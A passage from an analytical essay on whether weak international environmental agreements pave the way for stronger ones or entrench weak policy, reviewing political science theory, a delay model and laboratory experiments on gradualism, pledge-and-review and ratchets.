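Starting with a few ambitious countries can lead to larger total cuts later. Suppose seven countries each emit 100 units and would prefer cuts of 50, 40, 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent. If all seven negotiate together and decide by majority vote, they settle on 20 percent, the middle country's preference, and cut 140 units in total. If the three that want the largest cuts begin alone, they settle on 40 percent and cut only 120 units. But once a fourth country joins on the same terms, the smaller group cuts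 160 units, more than the agreement among all seven.

That fourth country needs a reason to join, since it wanted only 20 percent. It may have changed its mind, or the founders may offer it trade or money. Once all seven are members, a simple majority could vote to lower the cut back to 20 percent. To prevent this, the founders would need to adopt a rule that makes loosening harder, such as requiring a two-thirds vote, before the reluctant countries join.

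### Holding governments to their words

Norm-builders put less weight on costs. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as liberal states. They describe a life cycle that begins when campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a new norm. If enough governments adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly, because the rest want to look legitimate, fit in or think well of themselves. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

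Votes for women followed this pattern. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but only twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that acted before 1930 had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some acted with no domestic pressure. Support for banning land mines spread much faster. About 60 countries supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by December.

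In both cases the tipping point came when about a third of the world's countries had adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink think it rarely comes earlier, though they admit that nobody has a good theory of why it comes when it does. They also think some countries matter more than others, especially those whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. For land mines, these included France and Britain, which made the weapons. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out of the treaty. A third of the world's countries might emit very little of a given pollutant, so persuading the large emitters would matter more than reaching any particular number of countries.

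A weak agreement can help by putting a new norm in writing. This makes it clearer what counts as a violation and helps supporters coordinate their criticism. But a norm can start to spread without written international rules, as women's suffrage did before any international organisation had adopted it.

Activists can use a weak agreement even if the governments that signed it never meant to act on it. They compare what a minister promised with what the ministry is doing and publish the difference. The government can then change its policy, openly reject the promise or make excuses. Governments usually make excuses, which implies that they accept the rule applies to them, since otherwise they wouldn't need an excuse. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore treat excuses as evidence that a norm exists. When American officials explained why they had to keep land mines in South Korea, they were acknowledging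 a norm against using them. Chayes and Chayes go further and argue that human rights agreements, including the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975, helped set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe.

Campaigners are more likely to succeed when a norm is clear and specific. Finnemore and Sikkink also report that norms spread best when they promise legal equality or protect innocent people from bodily harm, particularly if the chain of causes between the act and the injury is short. Many of the people who campaigned for suffrage also campaigned for temperance, but the temperance campaign never reached a tipping point. Land mines suit this kind of campaign unusually well because anyone can see how a mine injures the person who steps on it. The chain from a power station to a flood on another continent is much longer and harder to see.

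Lawyers call a related process the hardening of soft law. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call law hard when its obligations are precise and binding and a third party, such as a court, has authority over them. Law becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Abbott and Snidal think governments often have good reasons to prefer softer forms. A soft agreement is easier to conclude, and it lets governments learn what burdens a rule would impose before they bind themselves to it. They can harden the agreement later, but they may keep it soft because that suits them.

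Hardening an agreement doesn't necessarily make it deeper. Shaffer and Pollack point out in *Hard v. Soft Law* that soft and hard rules can also work against each other. A government that dislikes a binding rule can promote a soft one that contradicts it.

Sue Biniaz, an American climate negotiator, told the *New York Times* in 2022 that international agreements are "just words" and that the whole enterprise fails if the words do not matter. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) assembled data on nearly 700 international environmental agreements to find out how much the words matter. They looked for goals that were specific, very ambitious and not legally binding, such as the Paris aim of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. They reasoned that such a goal could change policy only if some governments stood to gain from cooperating but held back because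 they did not know what others intended, what was technically possible or what others would regard as legitimate. The goal would also have to provide information these governments could not get elsewhere.

The researchers found 80 treaties with goals of this kind, in eight regime complexes (sets of overlapping agreements on one issue). In each complex they asked whether governments had set up ways to measure progress and had made costly changes beyond what they would otherwise have done. The goals could have led governments to take these steps in only two of the eight, on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer. Even there, the goals seem mostly to have encouraged governments that were already keen to act and to have brought in a few others. Reluctant governments responded to new science, changes in domestic politics and outside pressure or payment.

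These results are discouraging for anyone relying on stated goals alone, especially since Benveniste and colleagues estimated the largest effect the goals could have had. But they deliberately excluded goals that came with a matching legal or procedural obligation. If a framework convention works because its members meet every year and eventually negotiate a protocol, their method would count the protocol as an effect of the meetings, not the goal. The evidence is therefore stronger against inspiring language than against weak treaties in general.

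### Many bodies at once

Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that governments were unlikely to build a single comprehensive climate regime, because their interests differed too much and nobody knew enough about which policies would work. Keohane and Victor instead defended a set of loosely linked bodies, though they acknowledged that it could become chaotic. Countries could deal with forests in one body, technology in another and industrial gases in a third, without waiting for agreement on all of them. This arrangement is also easier to adapt, because governments can change or abandon one body and keep the others.

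A complex of this kind already exists for the climate. *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance* (Rowan, 2019) counts more than 60 climate institutions that governments created outside the UN-led process. Their number began to rise steadily in the early 2000s, as the UN talks stalled. One helps countries design domestic carbon markets, another supports transparency in climate policy, and a third brings together the largest economies. Most have far fewer members than the UN treaties.

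Rowan argues that governments join these bodies for opposite reasons. Those frustrated by slow progress join institutions that build capacity and support ambitious cooperation, while those afraid of a costly new treaty join institutions that focus on negotiation and help to undermine effective cooperation. Powerful countries can also use a fragmented system to get their way. Counting these bodies is therefore a poor way to judge whether they are helping.

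Rowan also found that the pattern of a country's memberships was associated with how ambitious its Paris target was. Defenders of a regime complex would hope for roughly this result. But a government that already planned an ambitious target would be more likely to join the ambitious bodies, so the association doesn't show that membership raised any country's target.

There also has to be a way to turn many separate efforts into stronger common rules. Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, and Victor propose one in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), with the ozone treaty as their main model. Governments agree on a broad goal but treat it as provisional, because nobody yet knows how to reach it. Companies and local regulators try different methods and report the results to their peers. The parties use the results to revise the goal and turn successful methods into general requirements. Those who refuse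 to take part face a penalty.

In steelmaking, for instance, the provisional goal might be to halve emissions per tonne within fifteen years. One plant tries hydrogen, and another captures its carbon dioxide. If hydrogen works, regulators tighten the standard for everyone, and if neither method works, they extend the deadline. A company that tried and failed gets more time, but one that refused to try loses access to the members' markets. Sabel and Victor want this penalty to be so severe that even a company with serious doubts would rather look for a solution.

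The approach suits problems that people can divide into parts. In an earlier brief for the Stanley Foundation, written after the Paris conference, Sabel and Victor called this division "a crucial first step toward effective cooperation", because small groups could then work on particular problems without waiting for every nation to sign. The groups also need reliable information about what each experiment achieved, and markets that outsiders would not want to lose. For example, if three small countries banned imports of dirty steel, producers would probably not change how they make it.

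If a system of weak agreements is working, governments should write methods that succeed in one institution into the rules of others, and goals should change as new results come in. Some goals should become weaker, because a goal that never weakens is probably not being set in response to evidence. Countries that refuse to take part should sometimes face consequences. Governments that meet in sixty institutions still have only separate weak agreements if no institution changes its rules in response to what another learns.

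### Where the defences conflict

People often combine these arguments, but the arguments lead to conflicting advice about how to write a first agreement, including which countries should join. Chayes and Chayes accept weak duties partly because they allow nearly every country to be included. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom see advantages in admitting reluctant countries later, and Sabel and Victor want small groups to go ahead without them. According to Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, consensus decision-making has paralysed the World Trade Organization for more than a decade and severely hindered climate diplomacy in the same way.

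Norm-builders need a sizeable share of countries, though not all of them, and a club of rich countries may have trouble persuading the rest that its rules describe how any decent government behaves. Members of a small club can also meet their targets while world emissions stay the same, if steelmakers move to countries outside it. They could prevent this by taxing or banning imports of dirty steel, but defenders of weak agreements also disagree about such penalties.

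Chayes and Chayes think sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. They think countries usually break treaties because the wording is unclear, they lack the capacity to comply or large changes take time, and that the remedy is to clarify the wording, provide money or wait. Their critics reply that this may fit shallow treaties better than deep ones, since a country that has promised to give up more has more to gain by cheating. An incrementalist could answer that penalties can be added later, when the duties become demanding, but countries that expect to break the rules would then have to agree to be punished.

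Sabel and Victor want penalties from the beginning. This makes them unusual allies for defenders of weak agreements, because a government that must experiment seriously or lose its export markets has accepted a fairly deep commitment. They defend starting with uncertain goals, not undemanding ones. Penalties also make the first agreement harder to reach, since governments often choose soft law to avoid the possibility of punishment, and some would refuse to sign.

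The conflict over goals gets less attention. Campaigners need clear, fixed promises so that they can show when a government has broken one, but Sabel and Victor's approach relies on goals that change as people learn. It is hard to shame a minister for missing a target that everyone expected to revise. Urpelainen's combination of a fixed dream and flexible small wins may not solve this, because Benveniste and colleagues found little sign that distant goals move reluctant governments. Campaigners might do better to hold governments to duties that do not depend on the target, such as publishing results on time and publicly explaining why an experiment failed.

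## How a weak agreement could block a stronger one

The meetings, reports and officials that might make a second agreement easier to reach could also make governments comfortable with the first. Scholars have described several ways this could happen. Some involve bad faith, but others require only that governments misjudge their own record or find change too much trouble.

### Easy treaties and good records

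Chayes and Chayes belonged to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school. Its members found that states mostly keep their treaties without the threat of punishment and concluded that future treaties could also rely on advice, money and openness. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion, because states mostly write treaties they expect to keep. A good record on undemanding treaties is therefore very little evidence of how the same states would behave under demanding ones.

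In one model, two countries each start with a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would do better still by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. A country can deter cheating only by threatening to raise its tariff again for a while. A punishment lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even if a single violation ended cooperation permanently, the two countries could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

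As the tariff cuts in an agreement get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A government that already has the tariff it wants loses little by lowering it slightly, so it has little to gain by raising it again. In a model of such an agreement, doubling a small cut roughly doubles what the countries gain from cooperating but roughly quadruples what each could gain by cheating.

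The history of oil pollution from tankers fits the argument fairly well. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Penalties were not the only reason, because the new rule was also much easier to check.

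Selection becomes an obstacle only when governments conclude from their excellent compliance record that they can do without penalties. They then cannot agree on anything deeper, because none of them trusts the others to keep it.

Downs and colleagues cite the history of trade agreements as evidence that enforcement has to grow as agreements deepen, but it is also a case of a weakly enforced agreement that grew into a stronger one. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they agreed to much more demanding rules and made rulings binding unless every member rejected them. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation "may begin" this way. Their argument therefore shows that a record of keeping weak agreements is a poor reason to expect a stronger one, but not that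 governments should refuse weak agreements.

They also concede that new technology, changing prices, political transitions and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If so, a first agreement may matter less than either side thinks.

### Treaties written for the next election

Political leaders have their own reasons to avoid strong penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders want trade penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can still protect an industry when its lobbyists offer enough support. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2020) propose a different motive, that signing a treaty with uncertain compliance can help a government win the next election.

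Battaglini and Harstad call a treaty weak if its sanctions are too small to guarantee that a country will comply whoever is in power. A weak treaty can still have very ambitious targets.

The model has a country whose pollution harms a foreign one, two political parties, and a median voter whose choice decides the election. Cutting pollution is costly for everyone at home, but the green party minds the cost least and the brown party minds it most. The party in office negotiates a treaty with the foreign government, which requires the cut and sets a sanction for failing to make it. The country then holds an election, and the winner either makes the cut or accepts the sanction, whichever it minds less.

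Suppose the cut costs the green party 4 units, the median voter 6 and the brown party 10. These invented figures illustrate how the size of the sanction affects the election.

| Sanction | If the green party wins | If the brown party wins | Cost to the voter (green / brown) | Treaty favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Refuses | Refuses | 3 / 3 | Neither party |
| 5 | Complies | Refuses | 6 / 5 | Brown party |
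| 9 | Complies | Refuses | 6 / 9 | Green party |
| 11 | Complies | Complies | 6 / 6 | Neither party |

A green government gains most from a sanction just under 10, because the voter would then rather comply and only the green party would. A brown government prefers a sanction just over 4, because the green party would still make an expensive cut to avoid it, while the voter would rather accept it. Neither government gains votes from a sanction of 11, because both parties would then behave the same way.

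The main result is that if holding office is valuable enough, an incumbent from either party always signs a weak treaty. This happens even when a strong treaty, or no treaty at all, would be better for the median voter and the foreign country taken together. Incumbents also promise more than they would if they were not worried about the election, partly to make up for the chance that their successors will not comply.

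In one version of the model, governments can invest in technology that makes the cut cheaper. The incumbent deliberately invests too little, because it would lose its electoral advantage if the cut became cheap enough for both parties to accept. Small early programmes may therefore not lower the cost of a later deal as much as incrementalists hope, since the politicians running them may not want costs to fall that far. In another version, governments can invest too much, using expensive technology in place of sanctions.

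The Kyoto talks provide some support. In a 2016 version of the paper, Battaglini and Harstad recount that American negotiators planned to offer only a return to 1990 emissions, but accepted a 7 percent cut after Vice President Al Gore took charge. A senior official involved in the talks said that Gore was planning to run for president in 2000 and expected climate policy to win votes. Gore lost, and the new administration dropped the treaty.

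Battaglini and Harstad's statistical evidence is weaker. Across 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, democracies were more likely to sign within five years, as the theory predicts, but they might sign for many other reasons. The researchers also examined carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries that could have joined seven treaties on air pollution. In a simple comparison, treaties seemed to reduce emissions more in democracies, but the effect seemed smaller in democracies when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries. The second method is better, but the result is not very secure because it reversed when the method changed.

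The theory also depends on voters caring about the treaty. In the model, if other issues mostly decide elections, a weak treaty does little for the incumbent and a strong one becomes more attractive again. Few voters follow treaty sanctions closely, though a symbolic issue like Kyoto may still move some of them. Democratic governments have also sometimes accepted real penalties, such as the trade sanctions that the Montreal Protocol allows against countries that violate it.

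The theory has a larger gap as an account of entrenchment, because it covers only one negotiation and one election and leaves out renegotiation. It can explain why a government would pass up an available strong treaty, but not how a weak treaty affects the next one. The next incumbent would face the same temptation to pass up a strong treaty, which might lead to a long series of weak ones, but elections would be causing all of them, and refusing the first would not make the second any stronger. The first treaty would itself do harm if, for example, it divided the parties over the issue and so made a later treaty harder to ratify.

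### Decoys

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who has attended United Nations environmental talks since 1999, argues that governments sometimes create "empty institutions", bodies that they deliberately design not to deliver policy. He says he has watched them do this several times. He thinks these bodies serve to hide the failure of negotiations and to make continued inaction look legitimate.

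In an interview for the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov explained how a weak agreement could prevent a stronger one. If talks produce nothing, the public knows, and campaigners keep pushing. If they produce an impressive-sounding body, governments can respond to further demands by saying they have already set something up. His examples include the UN Forum on Forests, which by his account has no power to make, carry out or fund policy, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009. He said governments had agreed before the Copenhagen conference began that it would not impose binding obligations.

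Dimitrov had unusually good access. He has been on the European Union's climate delegation since 2009, while most of the campaigners and journalists who attend these conferences never see the working sessions where delegates settle the text. He reports that delegates went through the forest forum's founding documents and removed every power it might have had. If so, they made it weak on purpose.

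It is much harder to show why they did it. Two governments might vote for the same text creating a powerless forum for opposite reasons, one because it wanted a strong forest treaty and could get nothing better, the other because it wanted to prevent anything stronger. Negotiators who want to block a treaty also have good reasons to hide it, and their opponents, including the European delegation Dimitrov belonged to, may be too quick to suspect them of it.

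Dimitrov had earlier offered a more innocent explanation in *Hostage to Norms* (2005), where he argued that governments feel bound by a general expectation to deal with environmental problems together. This makes it hard for them to walk away from failed talks, so they create hollow bodies instead. The paper also describes "decoy" institutions meant to prevent governance. A government could have both motives, and its public statements would sound much the same whichever was stronger.

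We can judge whether a weak agreement is entrenching weak policy without knowing whether governments intended it to. Dimitrov does not consider the Paris Agreement clearly empty, since many governments seriously wanted strong policy and each country has to make its plan more ambitious every five years. He still thinks that countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could use it as an excuse for weak policies, so even an agreement written in good faith can work as a decoy. A deliberate decoy can also fail to block stronger agreements. A year after Copenhagen, governments meeting in Cancún adopted a set of climate agreements that Dimitrov himself describes as very substantive.

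The weakest part of his argument is the claim that pressure would continue if talks openly failed. It might, but a public failure could also convince campaigners that the cause was hopeless, or give opponents evidence that other countries would never cooperate. Even an empty body gives campaigners a promise to cite and a meeting where they can cite it. A good case that the body had worked as a decoy would include examples of ministers using it to justify rejecting a specific proposal, and some evidence that the proposal could otherwise have succeeded.

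### Scattered forums and settled habits

Many weak agreements together may do more damage than any one of them alone. Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states benefit when international law consists of many narrow bodies with overlapping duties, and that these states work to keep it that way.

When international bodies each cover a narrow set of issues, weaker states find it harder to bargain across issues. A group of island states might offer access to its fishing grounds in return for deeper cuts in emissions, but it will struggle to make that trade if one body deals only with fish and another only with the climate. Overlapping authority also makes it hard for these bodies to fit their rules together. And because the arrangement looks as if nobody designed it, powerful states can avoid blame for its failures. Benvenisti and Downs conclude that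 only the powerful states can change the result.

Keohane and Victor saw the same features as advantages in climate policy, since governments can make progress in one body while another is stuck. Rowan found some support for this in the institutions that governments created outside the UN climate talks, many of which took up topics the talks had neglected. The legal scholar Anne Peters (2017) goes further, arguing that lawyers should stop complaining about fragmentation because courts and other bodies have developed ways to coordinate the different parts of international law. Benvenisti and Downs also came to see some promise in the courts, and devoted chapters of a later book, *Between Fragmentation and Democracy*, to cooperation among national judges.

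Peters's reply is convincing on conflicts between existing rules, but judges who reconcile a trade rule with a climate rule don't give the island states anything new to bargain with, and they can't impose an emissions limit that governments never agreed to. A better answer to Benvenisti and Downs is that powerful states might stay out of a single forum in which weaker states could outbargain them. The United States stayed out of Kyoto. Having many separate bodies blocks a stronger agreement only if the powerful states would have joined a more unified body.

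Voting rules can also protect a weak agreement. The UN climate talks require consensus, which in practice gives each of more than 190 countries a veto. A government that is content with the existing agreement can block changes without persuading anyone. Dimitrov recalled on the Ecopolitics Podcast that in 2007 Saudi Arabia objected to a map in a UN scientific report that showed how climate change would affect water supplies around the world. After a day and a half of separate talks, the other governments gave up and dropped the map.

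Consensus rules do not always let one country block an agreement. When Bolivia tried to block the Cancún agreements in 2010, the other countries adopted them anyway, though they might not have dared to override China or the United States. In trade, governments that could each veto rulings agreed to give up that power. Refusing a weak agreement would not remove the veto either, since no country has to join a treaty it dislikes. Consensus is harmful when governments that want to do more keep negotiating with the reluctant ones instead of making a separate agreement among themselves.

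The habits that form around a weak agreement may be harder to change than its rules. After ten or twenty years, the agreement has a staff, reporting forms, annual conferences and officials in every capital whose careers depend on knowing how it works. Replacing all this takes a great deal of effort, most of it wasted unless other governments do the same. According to *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022), institutions therefore tend to carry on even as the reasons for changing them mount, until the people involved expect everyone to attempt reform at the same time.

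This sort of lock-in can occur even when all the governments involved would prefer a better agreement. If reform depends on everyone expecting it at a particular time, one remedy is for the first agreement to set a date on which the parties must decide whether to replace it. A date for reviewing progress is less useful, because officials can prepare for a review with routine paperwork.

### How much delay is too much

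A weak agreement that delays a strong one may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm in the meantime. A simple model shows how much delay would cancel out the benefit. Suppose that a danger does the same amount of harm every year until governments reach a strong agreement, which ends the harm, and that the chance of reaching one is the same every year.

If that chance is 5 percent, the expected (average) wait is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 years. There is more than a one-in-three chance that governments will still have no strong agreement after 20 years. If we count one year of unreduced harm as one unit, the expected total harm is 20 units.

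If governments sign a weak agreement that cuts the yearly harm by 10 percent, the expected total harm becomes 0.9 divided by the new yearly chance of a strong agreement.

| | Yearly chance of a strong agreement | Expected wait | Yearly harm | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak agreement | 5% | 20 years | 1 | 20 |
| Weak agreement speeds up the strong one | 8% | 12.5 years | 0.9 | 11.25 |
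| Weak agreement breaks even | 4.5% | 22.2 years | 0.9 | 20 |
| Weak agreement delays the strong one | 4% | 25 years | 0.9 | 22.5 |

The break-even chance of 4.5 percent is a tenth lower than the original 5 percent. More generally, a weak agreement that cuts harm by a given percentage is worth having in the long run unless entrenchment reduces the yearly chance of a strong one by more than that percentage. With the same original chance of 5 percent, the break-even chance would be 3.5 percent for an agreement that cuts harm by 30 percent and 4.9 percent for one that cuts it by 2 percent.

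If an agreement doesn't reduce harm itself, as with Dimitrov's empty institutions or a framework convention that only sets up meetings, its value depends entirely on what follows. If the meetings raise the yearly chance of a stronger agreement from 5 to 6 percent, they prevent more than three years of harm on average, but if they lower it to 4 percent, they add five years.

Critics and defenders of weak agreements can both use the model, entering different figures for how such an agreement changes the yearly chance of a stronger one. They should at least agree to measure the cut in harm against what governments would have done anyway. Measured that way, the cut is probably small for many weak agreements.

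Nobody knows precisely how a weak agreement changes the yearly chance of a stronger one, and this uncertainty strengthens the critics' case. Suppose a weak agreement that cuts harm by 10 percent is equally likely to lower the yearly chance to 2 percent or raise it to 8 percent. The average chance is still 5 percent, but the expected harm is 45 units in the bad case and 11.25 in the good one, an average of about 28, compared with 20 for no weak agreement. The longer delay in the bad case adds more harm than the shorter delay in the good case prevents. Governments that are unsure whether a weak agreement will become entrenched therefore have good reason to give it an expiry date.

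The assumption of constant harm is often wrong. If yearly harm starts near zero and grows steadily, as it might when a pollutant builds up in the atmosphere, each year of delay does more harm than the last. A weak agreement that cuts harm by 10 percent then does more harm than good if it lowers the yearly chance of a strong one by more than about 5 percent. The model also counts harm over an unlimited future, so anyone concerned mainly with the next few years should give more weight to the immediate cut.

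The chance of a strong agreement probably changes over time. It may be close to zero for decades and then jump after a disaster, an election or an invention. If such events matter far more than anything negotiators do, a weak agreement has little effect on when a strong one comes, so it is worth having even if it reduces harm only slightly.

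## Laboratory and survey experiments on small first steps

Experimenters can test the effects of a first step on a small scale by giving some people an easy one and others none. Nobody can do this with real treaties, for example by rerunning the climate talks without the Kyoto Protocol to see whether governments would have agreed on something stronger. The experimental results suggest that small steps can build trust among the people who take them, but also that mild policies can weaken public demand for strong ones. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers with a few euros or dollars at stake, so we can learn more from the experiments about how these effects work than about how large they would be among governments.

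### Starting with small stakes

In July 2010, four economists brought 256 people, most of them students, to a computer laboratory at Renmin University of China in Beijing and put them in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and either gave a fixed stake to a group project or gave nothing. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone refused, those who had given lost their stake. The players could not talk, and after each round they learned only whether all four had given.

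With a stake of 14 points, a player who gives ends up with 34 points if the other three also give and 6 if they don't. Refusing leaves 20 points either way. Giving therefore does at least as well as refusing on average only if there is at least an even chance that all three others will give. If they decide independently, each has to be about 79 percent likely to do so. These thresholds are the same with a stake of 2. The lower stake helps because people expect others to be more willing to risk 2 points than 14.

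The economists compared three schedules, which all reached the same high stake (14 points in most sessions) by the seventh round.

| Stakes in rounds 1–6 | Groups | All four gave in round 7 | All four gave in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 18 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 throughout, then a jump to 14 | 18 | 33% | 33% |
| Rising by 2 a round, from 2 to 12 | 18 | 67% | 61% |

Ten more groups began at the high stake with a larger fee for turning up, to test whether money already earned explained the result. Only 30 percent succeeded in round 7. The gradual schedule clearly did better than starting high. Its advantage over the sudden jump is less certain, since a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time if the two schedules were equally good.

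About 70 percent of the groups that faced a sudden rise in the stake had cooperated at the low stake. When the stake rose, the share of individuals who contributed fell by only about 15 percentage points, but one refusal was enough to make a group's project fail. Groups that failed once rarely recovered. Six rounds of easy cooperation had not prepared many of these groups for a hard task, much as Downs and colleagues warned about undemanding treaties.

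The trust also didn't transfer well to new partners. After twelve rounds, the economists shuffled everyone into new groups and kept the stake high. In the first round after the shuffle, 86 percent of the people whose stakes had risen gradually gave, compared with 74 percent of the rest. Many of them now had partners with worse experiences, and by the second round the difference had disappeared. Trust between governments may be similarly fragile when an election replaces the people who built it.

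Cooperation is much easier in this game than in climate politics because a player who expects the others to give does best by giving too, so nobody gains by free riding. In a two-round experiment where players could gain by free riding, putting the larger stake second still worked best, but cooperation was low once the stakes were high. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* describes a repeated game between two parties with unequal information, in which starting small also raised the earnings of one of them. But when other researchers used subsidies to revive cooperation that had already failed, introducing a large subsidy all at once worked better than phasing it in.

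The Beijing experiment also leaves out the hardest part of getting from a weak agreement to a strong one, which is that governments have to agree to each increase. The economists raised the stakes themselves, on a schedule the players could not change. The experiment therefore supports putting gradually rising commitments into an agreement, but it doesn't show that governments which sign a weak agreement will later agree to strengthen it.

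### Grading each other's pledges

*An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a procedure modelled on the Paris Agreement. The experiment put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of five. Each student had five cheap chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen expensive ones worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond the fiftieth cut the chance of this "catastrophe" by two percentage points.

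Each expensive chip beyond the fiftieth cost €1 and was worth 45 cents to the person who gave it, with 5 cents coming from direct benefit and 40 cents from the lower chance of losing €20. It was worth €2.25 to the whole group, so giving one benefited the group at the giver's expense.

Each group first set a target by taking the median of its members' proposals. The members then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four conditions, the students also graded each other on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

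Reviews raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Students proposed an average target of 79 chips without a review and about 92 when they expected one straight after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose, but no review clearly increased contributions. The largest increase, 19 percent, came with the review at the end and could fairly easily be chance. If it is real, it matters, because the average probability of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent. The grades in the end review came too late to change what the students did, so any effect must have come from expecting them.

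The timing also changed what the students rewarded. Just after the pledges, they gave better grades to those who had promised more. At the end, they graded mainly on what people had given, and among people who gave the same amount, those who had promised more got worse grades. An early review can therefore reward governments for making promises, and only a later one can show whether they kept them.

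Free riders made a large difference. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one student across all eleven gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.7 such students each. When the other students saw these low contributions, they cut their own in the second stage. Letting people see what everyone is doing can therefore undermine trust as well as build it.

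Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews did harm, and recommended supplementing the Paris Agreement with other agreements rather than abandoning pledge and review. They noted that real pledges come in different units and are much harder to compare than the chips in their experiment. The experiment can't show whether pledging is better than nothing, or whether it takes the place of a binding agreement, because every group made pledges and none could make them binding.

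A later laboratory test, based on a different model of pledge and review, was more encouraging. The procedure helped groups earn more in every setting, even where theory predicted no benefit. The researchers suggested that people willing to cooperate if others did could use it to test their partners without risk. In Magdeburg, by contrast, students had to give up chips before seeing what others would actually contribute.

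### Ratchets and common minimums

The Paris rule that pledges should keep rising is a ratchet, a rule meant to prevent backsliding. But people who know that their current effort will set their future minimum have a reason to hold back. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, cite an example from Japan, where the government based future energy standards for televisions on the most efficient model sold in a base year. Manufacturers responded by making their televisions less efficient than they could have.

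Gallier and Sturm tested ratchets in a game where people repeatedly chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. Some could choose freely each round, some could never lower their contribution, and some had to raise it every round. Standard theory predicted the same total contributions in all three cases, but both ratchets reduced the total. People under the ratchets started low, and their later increases did not make up for it. Starting low made sense, because they could not cut back if others took advantage.

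Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, looked for a remedy. They combined new data with earlier results, for a total of 464 participants in groups of four. Each group played the same five-round game five times. In each round, every player had 100 tokens. A purely selfish player would contribute 15, but the group would do best if everyone contributed 90. The researchers measured cooperation on a scale from 0 percent (an average contribution of 15 tokens) to 100 percent (an average of 90).

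In two of the conditions, each player proposed a minimum before the game, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone in the first round. This minimum was binding in one condition and only recommended in the other, and the ratchet then applied in both.

| Rule | Cooperation overall | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 38% | 46% | 31% |
| Ratchet only | 25% | 35% | 19% |
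| Ratchet with recommended minimum | 34% | 49% | 30% |
| Ratchet with binding minimum | 49% | 42% | 55% |

With the ratchet alone, cooperation in the first round was 34 percentage points lower than with free choice. By the fifth round it was 7 points higher, which would look like success to anyone who saw only the end of the game. For the same reason, rising pledges under the Paris Agreement are weak evidence that its ratchet works, since governments that start too low have plenty of room to improve.

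The binding minimum helped because it made generous proposals safe. If three players propose 90 and the fourth proposes 30, nobody has to give more than 30. On the cooperation scale, the average minimum rose from about 19 percent in the first game to about 40 percent in the third, and people gave more than it required. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a weak agreement leading to a stronger one, because the players themselves chose to make a modest rule stricter. But they achieved only about half of the possible gain, and the evidence that they did better than groups with free choice is not very strong.

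The recommended minimum did at least as well as the binding one in the first game. Then players noticed that others were giving less than the minimum and started giving less themselves. By the last game, the average contribution was below the minimum the players had just set. Experimenters who stopped after one game might have concluded that enforcement was unnecessary.

Other experiments cited by Alt and colleagues also found that binding minimums raised cooperation, particularly when they applied to everyone and not just to volunteers. Redistributing the costs helped when some players had more to lose than others. The experiment shows how useful enforcement would be, but in the laboratory the software enforces the minimum. Governments would first have to agree on who would do this, and the experiment doesn't show how they could.

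Ratchets helped in some older experiments. Gallier and Sturm describe work by Dorsey (1992) and by Kurzban and colleagues (2001) in which people could raise their pledges but not lower them, while watching others' pledges change. Only the final pledge counted, so people could raise theirs a little and wait for others to match it. Governments revise their climate pledges only every five years and have to spend money in the meantime, so testing one another this way is much slower and more expensive for them.

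The Beijing schedule also rose step by step without causing people to hold back at the start. One likely reason is that the later stakes did not depend on players' earlier choices, so nobody could lower them by giving less at first. If that is right, governments should agree on later steps in advance instead of basing them on each country's early performance.

### When mild measures weaken demand for strong ones

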